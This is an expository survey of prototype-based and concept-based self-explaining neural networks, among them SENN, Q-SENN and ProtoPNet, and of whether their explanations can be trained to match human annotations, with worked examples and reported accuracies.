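# Prototype-based and concept-based self-explaining neural networks, and whether their explanations can be trained to match annotations

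## Self-explaining networks and what their explanations could be checked against

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit the labels in a dataset. The trained network often predicts well, but nobody can tell from millions of weights why it classified a photograph of a bird as "Arctic tern" and not "common gull". Researchers have two broad ways to get an explanation.

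A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a network after training. It is typically a heat map over the photograph, where bright pixels mark what supposedly influenced the prediction. A self-explaining network produces its own explanation by first computing something a person can inspect and then computing the prediction from that. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and notes that the literature also calls such networks "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable-by-design".

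Built-in explanations are attractive because they don't rely on a separate post-hoc method, which approximates the network from outside and can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a claim of inherent interpretability still needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. They point to attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input. Some researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that.

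### Prototypes and concepts

Ji and colleagues sort self-explaining networks into five families. Two of these families produce explanations made of parts that a person could plausibly check one by one.

A prototype is a learned vector (a list of numbers), usually tied to a training example or to part of one. The network turns a new input into vectors of the same kind, measures how close they are to each prototype, and uses these similarities to make a prediction. A birdwatcher does something similar when she identifies a bird because its head looks like the head in a field guide picture.

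A concept is a property people can recognise, which the network scores and uses to make its prediction. A network might classify a bird as a tern because it gives high scores to "red bill", "black cap" and "forked tail". Concept bottleneck models are the simplest case, since they predict labelled concepts and then use those to predict the class.

Papers use "concept" in different senses. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) defines a concept as a frequent or relevant pattern in the training data, whether or not it means much to a person, and a prototype as the vector that represents it. The narrower sense of "concept", a property that someone could name, is the useful one for comparing explanations with annotations, because annotators can only label what they can name.

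*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) proposed three requirements for a self-explaining network. The network should be transparent, meaning that a person can view its concepts or prototypes as inputs and that there is no further black box between them and the prediction. It should be diverse, so that its units don't all encode the same information. It should also be trustworthy, meaning that it is as accurate as a comparable ordinary network and that its explanations are stable for similar inputs and reflect what the input features actually contribute. Accuracy was a problem at the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the ordinary network reached 83.9%, while two earlier self-explaining designs, SENN and ProtoPNet, reached 76.3% and 67.8% on the same backbone. ProtoVAE reached 84.6%. None of the three requirements includes agreement with annotations, so a network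 could meet them all with prototypes that make no sense to an expert.

### Graphs and message passing

Some of the designs work on graphs, which are data made of nodes and edges. A molecule is the standard example, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A graph neural network (GNN) gives each atom a starting vector, which might encode its element, and then updates every atom's vector from the vectors of its neighbours. This is message passing. In the graph convolutional network, one common type, La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, describes the update as an average over neighbours followed by a learned matrix $W$:

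$$h_v^{(l)} = W \cdot \operatorname{mean}\{\,h_u^{(l-1)} : u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\,\}$$

where $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of atom $v$ after round $l$. Take ethanol without its hydrogens, a chain of carbon, carbon, oxygen. After one round the middle carbon's vector mixes information from the end carbon and the oxygen. After two rounds the end carbon's vector also contains something about the oxygen, though no bond joins them. To classify the whole molecule, say as soluble or insoluble, the network pools all the atom vectors into one and predicts from that. It can also predict a label for each node separately.

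Prototypes and concepts also apply to graphs. A graph prototype may correspond to a motif, a small recurring subgraph such as a ring or the oxygen-hydrogen group in ethanol, and a concept may be "contains a ring". A third form of explanation, common for both graphs and images, is an importance mask, which scores each node and edge (or each pixel) between 0 and 1 by how much it matters to the prediction.

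### What an annotation can look like

The available annotations differ in what they describe and in whose time they take.

| Annotation | What it can check | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept label: is the property present in this input? | A concept score | Someone who recognises the property; for many molecular properties, a program |
| Mask over pixels | The image region where a prototype matches, or an importance mask | Someone who draws a box or an outline on each image |
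| Mask over nodes and edges | The subgraph behind a prototype, or an importance mask | A chemist, or the rule that generated the data |
| Verdict on a whole prototype: keep it or drop it | The prototype itself | Someone who knows the subject and looks at each prototype once |

Concepts can be checked against concept labels almost by definition. Prototypes are harder to check because training produces them without names, so annotators have no list of them to work from before training. Annotators can instead mark where in an image a prototype should match, or judge the prototypes after training. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a system of the second kind by Bontempelli and colleagues, in which people tell the model which part-prototypes to use and which to ignore. Judging prototypes should generally take less work than marking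 images, since a network has far fewer prototypes than its dataset has images.

Masks are expensive to collect, and they are imprecise. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of training with explanations, gives the example of a radiologist who marks suspicious lesions on a CT scan to support a diagnosis. Such a mark is usually binary, inside or outside, while a model's explanation takes continuous values. Annotators also draw coarse boundaries that miss important parts or include irrelevant ones. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), which uses medical images, merges all the boxes for one abnormality into a single mask and ignores boxes for other abnormalities in the same image. It doesn't require the explanation to fill the mask, because a box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, and such a requirement would teach the model to spread its evidence over that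 tissue too.

La Rosa restricts evaluation against ground-truth explanations to simplified tasks where the rule is known and there is only one way to solve the task. An artificial graph dataset can meet that condition if its author made the label depend only on a certain motif. A radiologist's outline doesn't meet it, because the outline records how one expert would justify the diagnosis, and a network might have picked up another sign that is just as valid.

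### Training on the annotation

Given annotations, the obvious step is to train on them. Explanation supervision adds a term to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{distance}(\text{explanation}, \text{annotation})$$

The task loss measures prediction errors. The distance measures how much the explanation disagrees with the annotation, and could be the squared difference between two masks or the error on concept labels. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much this distance counts relative to the task loss. Gao and colleagues give this form with an optional third term that favors explanations with general properties, such as highlighting few features. The explanation has to be differentiable so that training can compute how a small change in each weight would alter it. A self-explaining network usually meets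 this requirement already, because its explanation is one of its layers.

The modern version for neural networks goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They were not the first to train on human reasons, and they cite Zaidan and colleagues, who had used passages highlighted by annotators to train text classifiers in 2007. Their contribution was a penalty that works for any differentiable model. As the explanation they took the input gradient, which says how much the output would move if one input feature changed slightly. An annotator supplies a matrix $A$, with $A_{nd} = 1$ where feature $d$ should be irrelevant for example $n$ and 0 elsewhere. The added term is

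$$\lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2$$

where $x_{nd}$ is the feature's value and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. In words, the loss grows whenever a feature marked as irrelevant has influence on the predicted log probabilities. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in the wrong places and not to enlarge them in the right ones, because even relevant features should have small gradients when an example lies far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be.

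Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and they added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The square is a confound, a feature that correlates with the label in training but is not a valid reason for it. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test images. With the squares marked in $A$, test accuracy returned to about 96%, the same network's accuracy on normal MNIST.

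Ross and colleagues recommended raising $\lambda_1$ until the two main loss terms are about the same size. The usual method, choosing the value that predicts best on held-out data, favors the wrong model when those data contain the same confound. They also found that, on a toy dataset in which two different rules both solved the task, 50 annotated examples, 0.2% of the data, were enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, provided that every training batch included them.

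Criticism of the method has mostly concerned the explanation it trains. *Right for Better Reasons* objects that input gradients only approximate the model's decision boundary, and constrains influence functions instead. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues more broadly that post-hoc heat maps don't reliably show what a model uses, and adds that the two parts of the loss can conflict, leaving the weights at a poor compromise. A self-explaining design at least partly answers the objection to post-hoc heat maps, since its explanation is a step in the computation, but it doesn't resolve the conflict within the loss. Most of this work is on images and text. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) lists a few graph methods, including GNES from 2021, though the paper on MEGAN, a self-explaining graph network, reported little work on explanation supervision for graphs.

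### Plausible and faithful

Ross and colleagues openly stated the assumption behind all of this, which is that constraining a model's explanations should change its behaviour if the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully. The argument depends mostly on the explanations being faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the prediction depends on. Agreement with an annotation measures plausibility. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a heat map that highlights the grey square is a faithful explanation of the ordinary network's prediction on Decoy MNIST, but no annotator would accept it.

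In the opposite, troublesome case, the prediction passes through a mask that matches the annotation, but the mask is still misleading about which pixels matter. Suppose a self-explaining network gives each region of a Decoy MNIST image an importance score and predicts from the sum of the regions' vectors, weighted by those scores. Annotators mark the digit, and explanation supervision pushes all the importance onto it, so the mask formed by the scores matches the annotation perfectly. But earlier layers compute each region's vector from pixels over a wide area, so the vector at the centre of the image can contain the shade of the square in the corner. If the last step uses that shade, repainting the square changes the prediction while the mask stays on the digit. The same problem can occur on graphs, where message passing carries information between nodes. In ethanol, a mask that keeps only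 the end carbon can still let information about the oxygen reach the prediction through that carbon's vector.

More annotation can't reveal an unfaithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human labels always test plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness have to interfere with the model, for instance by erasing the parts that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. These tests are still only proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies can lead to different conclusions. It still counts the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and which inputs, instead of asking for a yes or no.

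Recent evidence suggests that, at least for post-hoc explanations, training can make explanations match annotations better with little gain in accuracy. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of confound: a coloured square, a background that went with the garment, and a tint over the whole image. Training the heat map to stay within the garment's outline raised the share of importance inside it by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with randomised confounds by at most 1.6 points. A second method used the outline to cut away the background and trained on the garment alone as well as the original image. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility, and in several settings it lowered the measured faithfulness of the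 heat maps.

This is far short of the full recovery on Decoy MNIST, and it isn't clear why. Ross and colleagues used a small network and marked exactly the pixels that misled it. Dembinsky and colleagues used much larger networks and report averages, which probably include settings with little confounding to correct. They also tested ordinary networks, with heat maps computed from outside the network. In a self-explaining network, training on annotations changes the prototypes or concepts from which the prediction is computed, so there is some reason to hope for better results. Whether they are better depends on whether the network's design allows its prototypes or concepts to be trained to match what people annotate. It also depends on whether matching them makes the prediction depend on the right things, or only gives the same model a more agreeable explanation.

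## SENN: a linear model whose features and weights are learned

A linear model is about as easy to explain as a predictive model gets. It multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$$

If a linear model of house prices gives each square metre a weight of 3,000 euros, anyone can work out how much a house's size added to the estimate. But a linear model with one fixed weight per pixel works poorly on photographs. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced the self-explaining neural network (SENN), in which neural networks compute the features and weights of the linear formula. They tried to keep the model interpretable despite this change.

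### From fixed weights to learned ones

They first let the weights depend on the input, so that a network $\theta(x)$ computes a fresh set of weights for every image. Then they replaced the pixels, because people don't recognise a digit pixel by pixel but by its strokes and shapes. A second network $h(x)$ turns the image into a small number $k$ of concept scores. Leaving out the constant, the prediction is

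$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the degree to which concept $i$ is present, and $\theta_i(x)$ is how strongly it counts for or against a class in this image. The explanation is the list of $k$ pairs $(h_i(x), \theta_i(x))$. The definition does not fix $h$, which could consist of features designed by an expert or distances to prototypes. In the image experiments, the network learned $h$.

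Suppose a SENN classifies a handwritten digit using three concepts, labelled "diagonal stroke", "closed loop" and "horizontal bar" for convenience. The numbers below are invented and cover only two of the ten classes.

| Concept | $h_i(x)$ | Weight for "7" | Contribution to "7" | Weight for "2" | Contribution to "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
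| Horizontal bar | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Sum | | | 2.25 | | 1.12 |

The network predicts a 7, mostly because of the diagonal stroke. Without that concept, the scores would be 0.45 for "7" and 0.67 for "2", and the prediction would change. The explanation accounts exactly for the last step of the computation, but not for why a diagonal stroke is worth 2.0 in this image, because a neural network computes that number from the whole image.

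### Keeping the weights steady

This gap can leave the explanation with no content. A network could learn a single concept that always equals 1 and do all of its computation in that concept's weight. Then $f(x) = \theta(x)$, which is an ordinary neural network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints their model would be no more interpretable than any other deep network.

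They therefore require the weights to change slowly. Around every input $x_0$ there should be a neighbourhood and a constant $L$ such that

$$\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\, \|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

Inputs with similar concept scores then get similar weights, and the model behaves locally like a linear model in its concepts. The condition is hard to enforce directly, so training uses a penalty as a stand-in:

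$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J^h_x(x)\|$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f$ gives the change in the output for a small change in each pixel, and the Jacobian $J^h_x$ gives the same for each concept score. If the weights were constant, the two terms would be equal. Applying the product rule to $f = \sum_i \theta_i h_i$ shows what remains when they aren't:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \Big\| \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\|$$

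The penalty measures the part of the output's sensitivity that comes from the weights changing. It is zero when the weights are constant, but it can also be zero when several weights change and their effects cancel.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained SENN on MNIST with and without the penalty. Without it, slight changes to a digit produced very different and sometimes contradictory explanations. A small penalty ($\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-4}$) made the explanations more consistent. They saw the same effect on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. The model trained with the penalty produced more similar explanations for two people whose records differed only in the race variable.

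### Learning the concepts and showing them

SENN learns its concepts with an autoencoder. The encoder $h$ compresses an image into the $k$ concept scores, a decoder rebuilds the image from these scores alone, and training penalises the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. This forces the concepts to retain information about the image. A sparsity term pushes the network to describe each image with few active concepts, so that they overlap less. Training adds this autoencoder loss and the stability penalty to the task loss:

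$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi \times \text{autoencoder loss}$$

The trained concepts have numbers but no names, so each one has to be illustrated. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show the few training images that score highest for a concept and leave the viewer to work out what they have in common. One MNIST concept had mostly diagonal strokes, as in a 7, and another had stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10 the concepts mostly picked out dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. In one case the network mistook a deer for a ship and, judging by the explanation, the blue background had counted against "deer". Such explanations can help find a confound, but this depends on the viewer interpreting the concept correctly from a few images. Gautam and colleagues consider SENN only approximately transparent because training images stand in for the concept itself.

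### What the experiments measured

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on easy data. On MNIST, SENN reached 99.11% without it and 98.7% at the strongest setting, $\lambda = 1$. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The experiments on COMPAS and several small tabular datasets used the raw features as concepts, so they tested only the learned weights.

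Later comparisons on images were less favorable to SENN. Gautam and colleagues retrained it with the same backbone as an ordinary network and found it less accurate by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, 0.8 on photographs of house numbers, 3.2 on pictures of clothing, and 7.4 on hand-drawn sketches. The gap on sketches was close to the one on CIFAR-10.

To test faithfulness, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set one concept's weight to zero, measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and checked whether the drop correlated with the concept's relevance score. Removing a concept is cleaner than removing a pixel, which has to be replaced with some other value. But the test is rather easy for SENN, because deleting concept $i$ lowers the class score by exactly $\theta_i h_i$, whatever the concept encodes. The test therefore can't show whether a concept labeled "diagonal stroke" responds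 to diagonal strokes.

The stability test was more demanding. It searched near each input for the point where the explanation changed most relative to the change in the concepts. SENN was substantially more stable than the post-hoc methods tested, including the widely used LIME and SHAP. If anything, the comparison was harder on SENN, because its search could follow gradients and was therefore more thorough, while LIME's was limited to 40 evaluations per input.

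However, the measure divides the change in weights by the change in concepts, so an explanation counts as stable if its concepts change completely while its weights stay the same. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to an image that would keep the prediction the same but move the concept scores towards those of a different digit. A 9 that the network still classified as a 9 ended up with concept scores close to those of a 2, while its weights hardly changed. Over the whole test set, the concept scores of an altered image were typically closer to those of an image of another digit than the scores of ordinary images of the same digit were to each other. Zheng and colleagues proposed constraining $h$ as well, or training it on such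 altered images.

### Why a concept need not mean anything

No term in SENN's loss measures whether a concept means anything to people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list "grounding" among their requirements for concepts, meaning that people should be able to interpret a concept immediately, but they address it only by showing examples after training.

The loss only weakly constrains which concepts a SENN learns. Suppose a trained SENN has one concept $a$ for loops and another concept $b$ for vertical lines, and we replace them with $a + b$ and $a - b$. If the new weights are $(\theta_a + \theta_b)/2$ and $(\theta_a - \theta_b)/2$, every prediction stays the same. A decoder can recover $a$ and $b$ from their sum and difference, so the reconstruction is just as good, and the stability penalty doesn't change either. Only the sparsity term can differ between the two versions. It is lower for concepts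 that are rarely active, which may or may not be ones people have a word for.

In practice, some learned concepts do match human ones. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) compared the five concepts of a SENN trained on MNIST with four human concepts: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. One SENN concept had a correlation of 0.71 with vertical lines, and two others matched horizontal lines and loops. The remaining two matched none of the four well. They may encode a nameable concept that wasn't on the list, or a mixture like $a + b$. MNIST is about the most favourable case, since digits consist of very few kinds of stroke.

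### Adding concept labels

The obvious remedy is to train $h$ on concept labels. Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, trained the same design with and without them. They kept SENN's concept encoder and decoder but removed the large network that computes the weights. In its place, one simple layer predicts the class from the concept scores, and a separate, ordinary classifier predicts it from the backbone's features. The basic loss is

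$$\mathcal{L}_C + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_R + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_F$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classifier's error, $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the reconstruction error, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ penalises disagreement between the two predictions. If concept labels are available, a further term $\mu\, \mathcal{L}_E$ penalises the difference between the scores and the labels.

Two of their four datasets have such labels. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes, and CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species with 312 attributes.

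| | AwA2, no labels | AwA2, labels | CUB, no labels | CUB, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's prediction | 81.04% | 85.70% | 63.05% | 65.28% |
| Accuracy predicting from concepts alone | 79.29% | 83.30% | 61.49% | 62.59% |
| Agreement between the two predictions | 97.84% | 97.19% | 97.52% | 95.87% |
| Distance of concepts from their labels | 0.97 | 0.89 | 1.29 | 1.14 |

Concept labels improved the accuracy of Sarkar and colleagues' model on both AwA2 and CUB. SENN was less accurate in every setting, with 76.41% on AwA2 and 58.81% on CUB. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts only from labelled concepts, reached 81.61% and 64.17%. On CUB, this was higher than the accuracy of Sarkar and colleagues' concepts alone. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, have no concept labels. On these datasets, Sarkar and colleagues' model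 reached 91.68% and 65.09%, and its concepts alone reached 90.86% and 59.73%.

The effect of labels on the concepts themselves is harder to judge. Sarkar and colleagues report the distance between concept scores and labels, but not how many concepts the model got right. Training with labels reduced this distance by only 8% on AwA2 and 12% on CUB. The comparison is also unreliable, because a model trained without labels learns its concepts in no particular order, so its concept 17 need not correspond to attribute 17.

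More seriously, the model's prediction no longer passes through the concepts. Sarkar and colleagues separated the two to avoid losing accuracy, but the network is therefore not self-explaining in the strict sense. The concepts produce a second prediction, which is trained to agree with the first. On CUB with labels, the two disagree on about one image in 24, slightly more often than without labels. The separation also undermines their intervention test, which set the strongest concepts to zero and predicted again from the rest. Accuracy on CUB fell to 32.59% with labels and 34.38% without, which they take as evidence of faithfulness. But that is the accuracy of the concept branch, and zeroing a concept can't change the prediction the model actually outputs.

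### Constant weights: Q-SENN and its successors

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses the original formula. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) combined labelled concepts with SENN's unlabelled ones. The papers that scaled SENN to large image datasets simplified the formula by making the weights constant.

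In *Q-SENN*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) allow only three relations between a feature and a class: for, against or neutral. They train an ordinary network, select 50 of its features, and compute a sparse last layer in which each class uses five features on average. They round the weights in that layer to $+\alpha$, $-\alpha$ or 0, retrain the features with these weights fixed, and repeat the cycle. Because the weights are the same for every input, the stability penalty is zero. All the difficult learning then has to happen in the features, whereas SENN put most of its capacity into $\theta$.

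Q-SENN nearly closed the accuracy gap with the ordinary network, scoring 85.9% against 86.7% on CUB and 74.3% against 76.1% on ImageNet. (The CUB figures aren't comparable with those of Sarkar and colleagues, who used a smaller version of the dataset and a smaller network.) Its most interesting result is on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the background correlates with the species in training but not in the test. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 39.4%, while Q-SENN's fell only to 67.3%, even though Q-SENN had no annotation of what counts as background. A concept bottleneck model trained on the bird attributes scored 36.9%. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a model with so few connections can't learn all the spurious correlations and has to rely on more general features.

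It is less certain whether those features mean anything to people. On average, a Q-SENN feature's activation differed between birds with and without its best-matching attribute by 2.2 times the feature's mean activation. The figure was 1.0 for the ordinary network and 3.0 for the concept bottleneck model. Without the rounding step it was 3.1, higher than for the concept bottleneck model, which was trained on the attributes, so it probably isn't a very good measure of meaning. Norrenbrock and colleagues also used CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to name the features automatically. When they checked CLIP's names against the labels, the names ranked 43rd on average among all 312 attributes, compared with about 157th for random choice. They ran no study with people and say that one is needed.

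*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), one of two successors published that year, assigns exactly five features to each class, all with equal positive weight, and chooses them by solving an optimisation problem. Two similar species can then differ in a single feature. For example, the model distinguishes two cowbirds by a red eye. QPM's accuracy on CUB was 85.1%, about the same as Q-SENN's 84.7% in the same set-up. Norrenbrock and colleagues also used the bird attributes to check whether species that people describe similarly share features in the model, and QPM scored 47.9% against Q-SENN's 23.4%. They chose not to measure whether individual features match human concepts, because a single feature probably still responds to several unrelated things.

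*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss meant to make the features more grounded and reports 99% of the accuracy of non-interpretable models. When the evidence is too weak to single out one class, the model can predict a set of classes that share the strongest features, such as several black birds when the eye isn't clearly visible. Like QPM, it learns its features without concept labels.

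## ProtoPNet: classifying an image by comparing its parts with training examples

A SENN concept is a number without a name or a picture, so people have to guess its meaning from the training images that score highest on it. Prototype networks remove some of this guesswork by tying each learned unit to a training example.

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compares whole images with prototypes. Its network has an encoder and a decoder, like SENN's. The encoder compresses an MNIST digit into 40 numbers, and the network stores 15 prototype vectors of the same length. The network computes the squared distance from the encoded digit to each prototype, and a linear layer turns the 15 distances into a score for each of the ten digits. The decoder can turn any prototype into an image because the prototypes are in the same vector space as the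 encoded images.

Two terms in the loss keep these drawings meaningful. One pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training image, so that the decoder draws something similar to the training data. The other pulls every encoded image towards at least one prototype, so that the prototypes cover the whole dataset. The network classified 99.22% of the MNIST test images correctly, against 99.23% for a comparable network without prototypes or decoder.

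Photographs are harder to generate than digits, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes on natural images. Their prototypical part network (ProtoPNet) has no decoder. Each of its prototypes represents part of an image, such as a bird's head, and is shown as a piece of a real training photograph.

### From a photograph to class scores

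An ordinary image network, called the backbone, turns a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a feature map, which is a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each of the 49 vectors describes one patch of the image. A prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 species in CUB ten prototypes, 2,000 in all.

For every patch $z$ and every prototype $p$, the network computes the squared distance $d = \|z - p\|^2$ and converts it into a similarity:

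$$s = \log \frac{d + 1}{d + \varepsilon}$$

The similarity is highest when the patch equals the prototype and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite at $d = 0$. Each prototype has 49 similarities, one per patch, and the network keeps only the largest (max-pooling), so a tern's head counts equally wherever it appears in the picture.

A linear layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the similarities. At the start of training, a prototype has weight 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The score follows SENN's formula, with the similarities as the concept scores $h_i$ and weights that don't depend on the input.

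Suppose there are only two classes, tern and gull, with one prototype each. The patch closest to the tern prototype is at squared distance 0.1, and no patch comes closer to the gull prototype than 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the similarities are

$$s_{\text{tern}} = \log \frac{1.1}{0.1001} \approx 2.40 \qquad s_{\text{gull}} = \log \frac{5}{4.0001} \approx 0.22$$

and the class scores are

$$\text{tern: } 2.40 - 0.5 \times 0.22 = 2.29 \qquad \text{gull: } 0.22 - 0.5 \times 2.40 = -0.98$$

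Softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, gives the tern 96%. A user would see the tern prototype's training patch, the matching region of the new photograph, and their similarity score of 2.40. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a prototypical head with a similarity of 6.5 and a prototypical wing with a similarity of 4.4.

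To find the matching region, the method enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. This assumes that a patch's vector describes the pixels in that patch, which is doubtful because the backbone computes each vector from a much wider area.

### Training the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the linear layer stays fixed while the backbone and the prototypes change to reduce the loss

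$$\text{classification error} + \lambda_1\, \text{Clst} + \lambda_2\, \text{Sep}$$

The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over all training images. Lowering it brings at least one patch of each tern photograph closer to a tern prototype. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of all other classes. Lowering it pushes the patches of tern photographs away from gull prototypes.

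The −0.5 weights also lead the training to favor parts that distinguish one species from the rest. If a tern prototype came to represent a white belly, gull photographs would match it too. Their gull score would fall, and both the classification error and the separation cost would rise.

After this stage, each prototype is a vector that can't be viewed directly as an image. The second stage, which Chen and colleagues call projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class. The prototype is then identical to the vector of a known image patch, so the patch can be shown as an exact match for the prototype, whereas SENN's examples are approximations made afterwards.

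Moving the prototypes could harm the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are at least

$$2m' \log\big((1 + \delta)(2 - \delta)\big)$$

apart, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. This is a weak guarantee. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap has to be almost 14, more than the woodpecker's head and wing similarities put together. In practice projection seems to do little damage. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, measured accuracy before and after it in a later design and found changes of half a percentage point at most.

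The third stage fits the linear layer while everything else stays fixed. Chen and colleagues wanted few explanations of the form "this is a tern because it doesn't look like a gull", so they added a penalty on the size of the negative weights, which drives most of them towards 0. In the two-class example, removing the negative weights leaves scores of 2.40 and 0.22 and lowers the tern's probability to 90%.

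All three stages use only the species label of each image, with no annotations of parts such as heads or wings. The main experiments also used some location information, because Chen and colleagues cropped every photograph to the bounding box that CUB supplies around the bird. Barnett and colleagues later trained a medical version, IAIA-BL, on a radiologist's markings.

### Accuracy on birds

The fairest comparison is with the same backbone, trained on the same cropped photographs without a prototype layer.

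| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Using prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it on the two oldest backbones. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes in the explanation. Cropping photographs to the bounding boxes affected accuracy more than using prototypes. On uncropped photographs, ProtoPNets with the VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 backbones reached only 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%.

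Bird species probably suit the method, since they share a body plan and differ in details. In the comparison by Gautam and colleagues, ProtoPNet lost far more accuracy on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are more varied.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

Two thousand prototypes are too many for a person to look through, and the number grows with every added class. Many are also duplicates in a sense. For example, two species of yellow warbler each need their own prototype for yellow feathers, and the separation cost penalizes each prototype for resembling the other species.

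ProtoPool, by Rymarczyk and colleagues, shares one pool of 202 prototypes among all 200 species. Each species has ten slots, and the network learns which prototype fills each slot. A hard choice between prototypes would not be differentiable, so every slot starts as a probability distribution over the whole pool. Gumbel-Softmax gradually concentrates the distribution until one prototype has a probability close to 1. An extra loss term keeps the same prototype from filling two slots of one species. Removing that term lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 82.4%, and removing Gumbel-Softmax as well lowered it to 65.1%.

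ProtoPool also changes how the similarity score is calculated. ProtoPNet's max-pooling gives a high score to a prototype that resembles every patch in the image, and such a prototype often represents background. ProtoPool subtracts the average similarity over all patches from the maximum, so a prototype scores highly only if it matches a small area much better than the rest. The change made almost no difference to accuracy. Rymarczyk and colleagues asked 40 crowd workers to rate from 1 to 5 how salient the highlighted features were, and the average rating rose from 2.85 to 3.66. However, a salient feature can still have little to do with the species.

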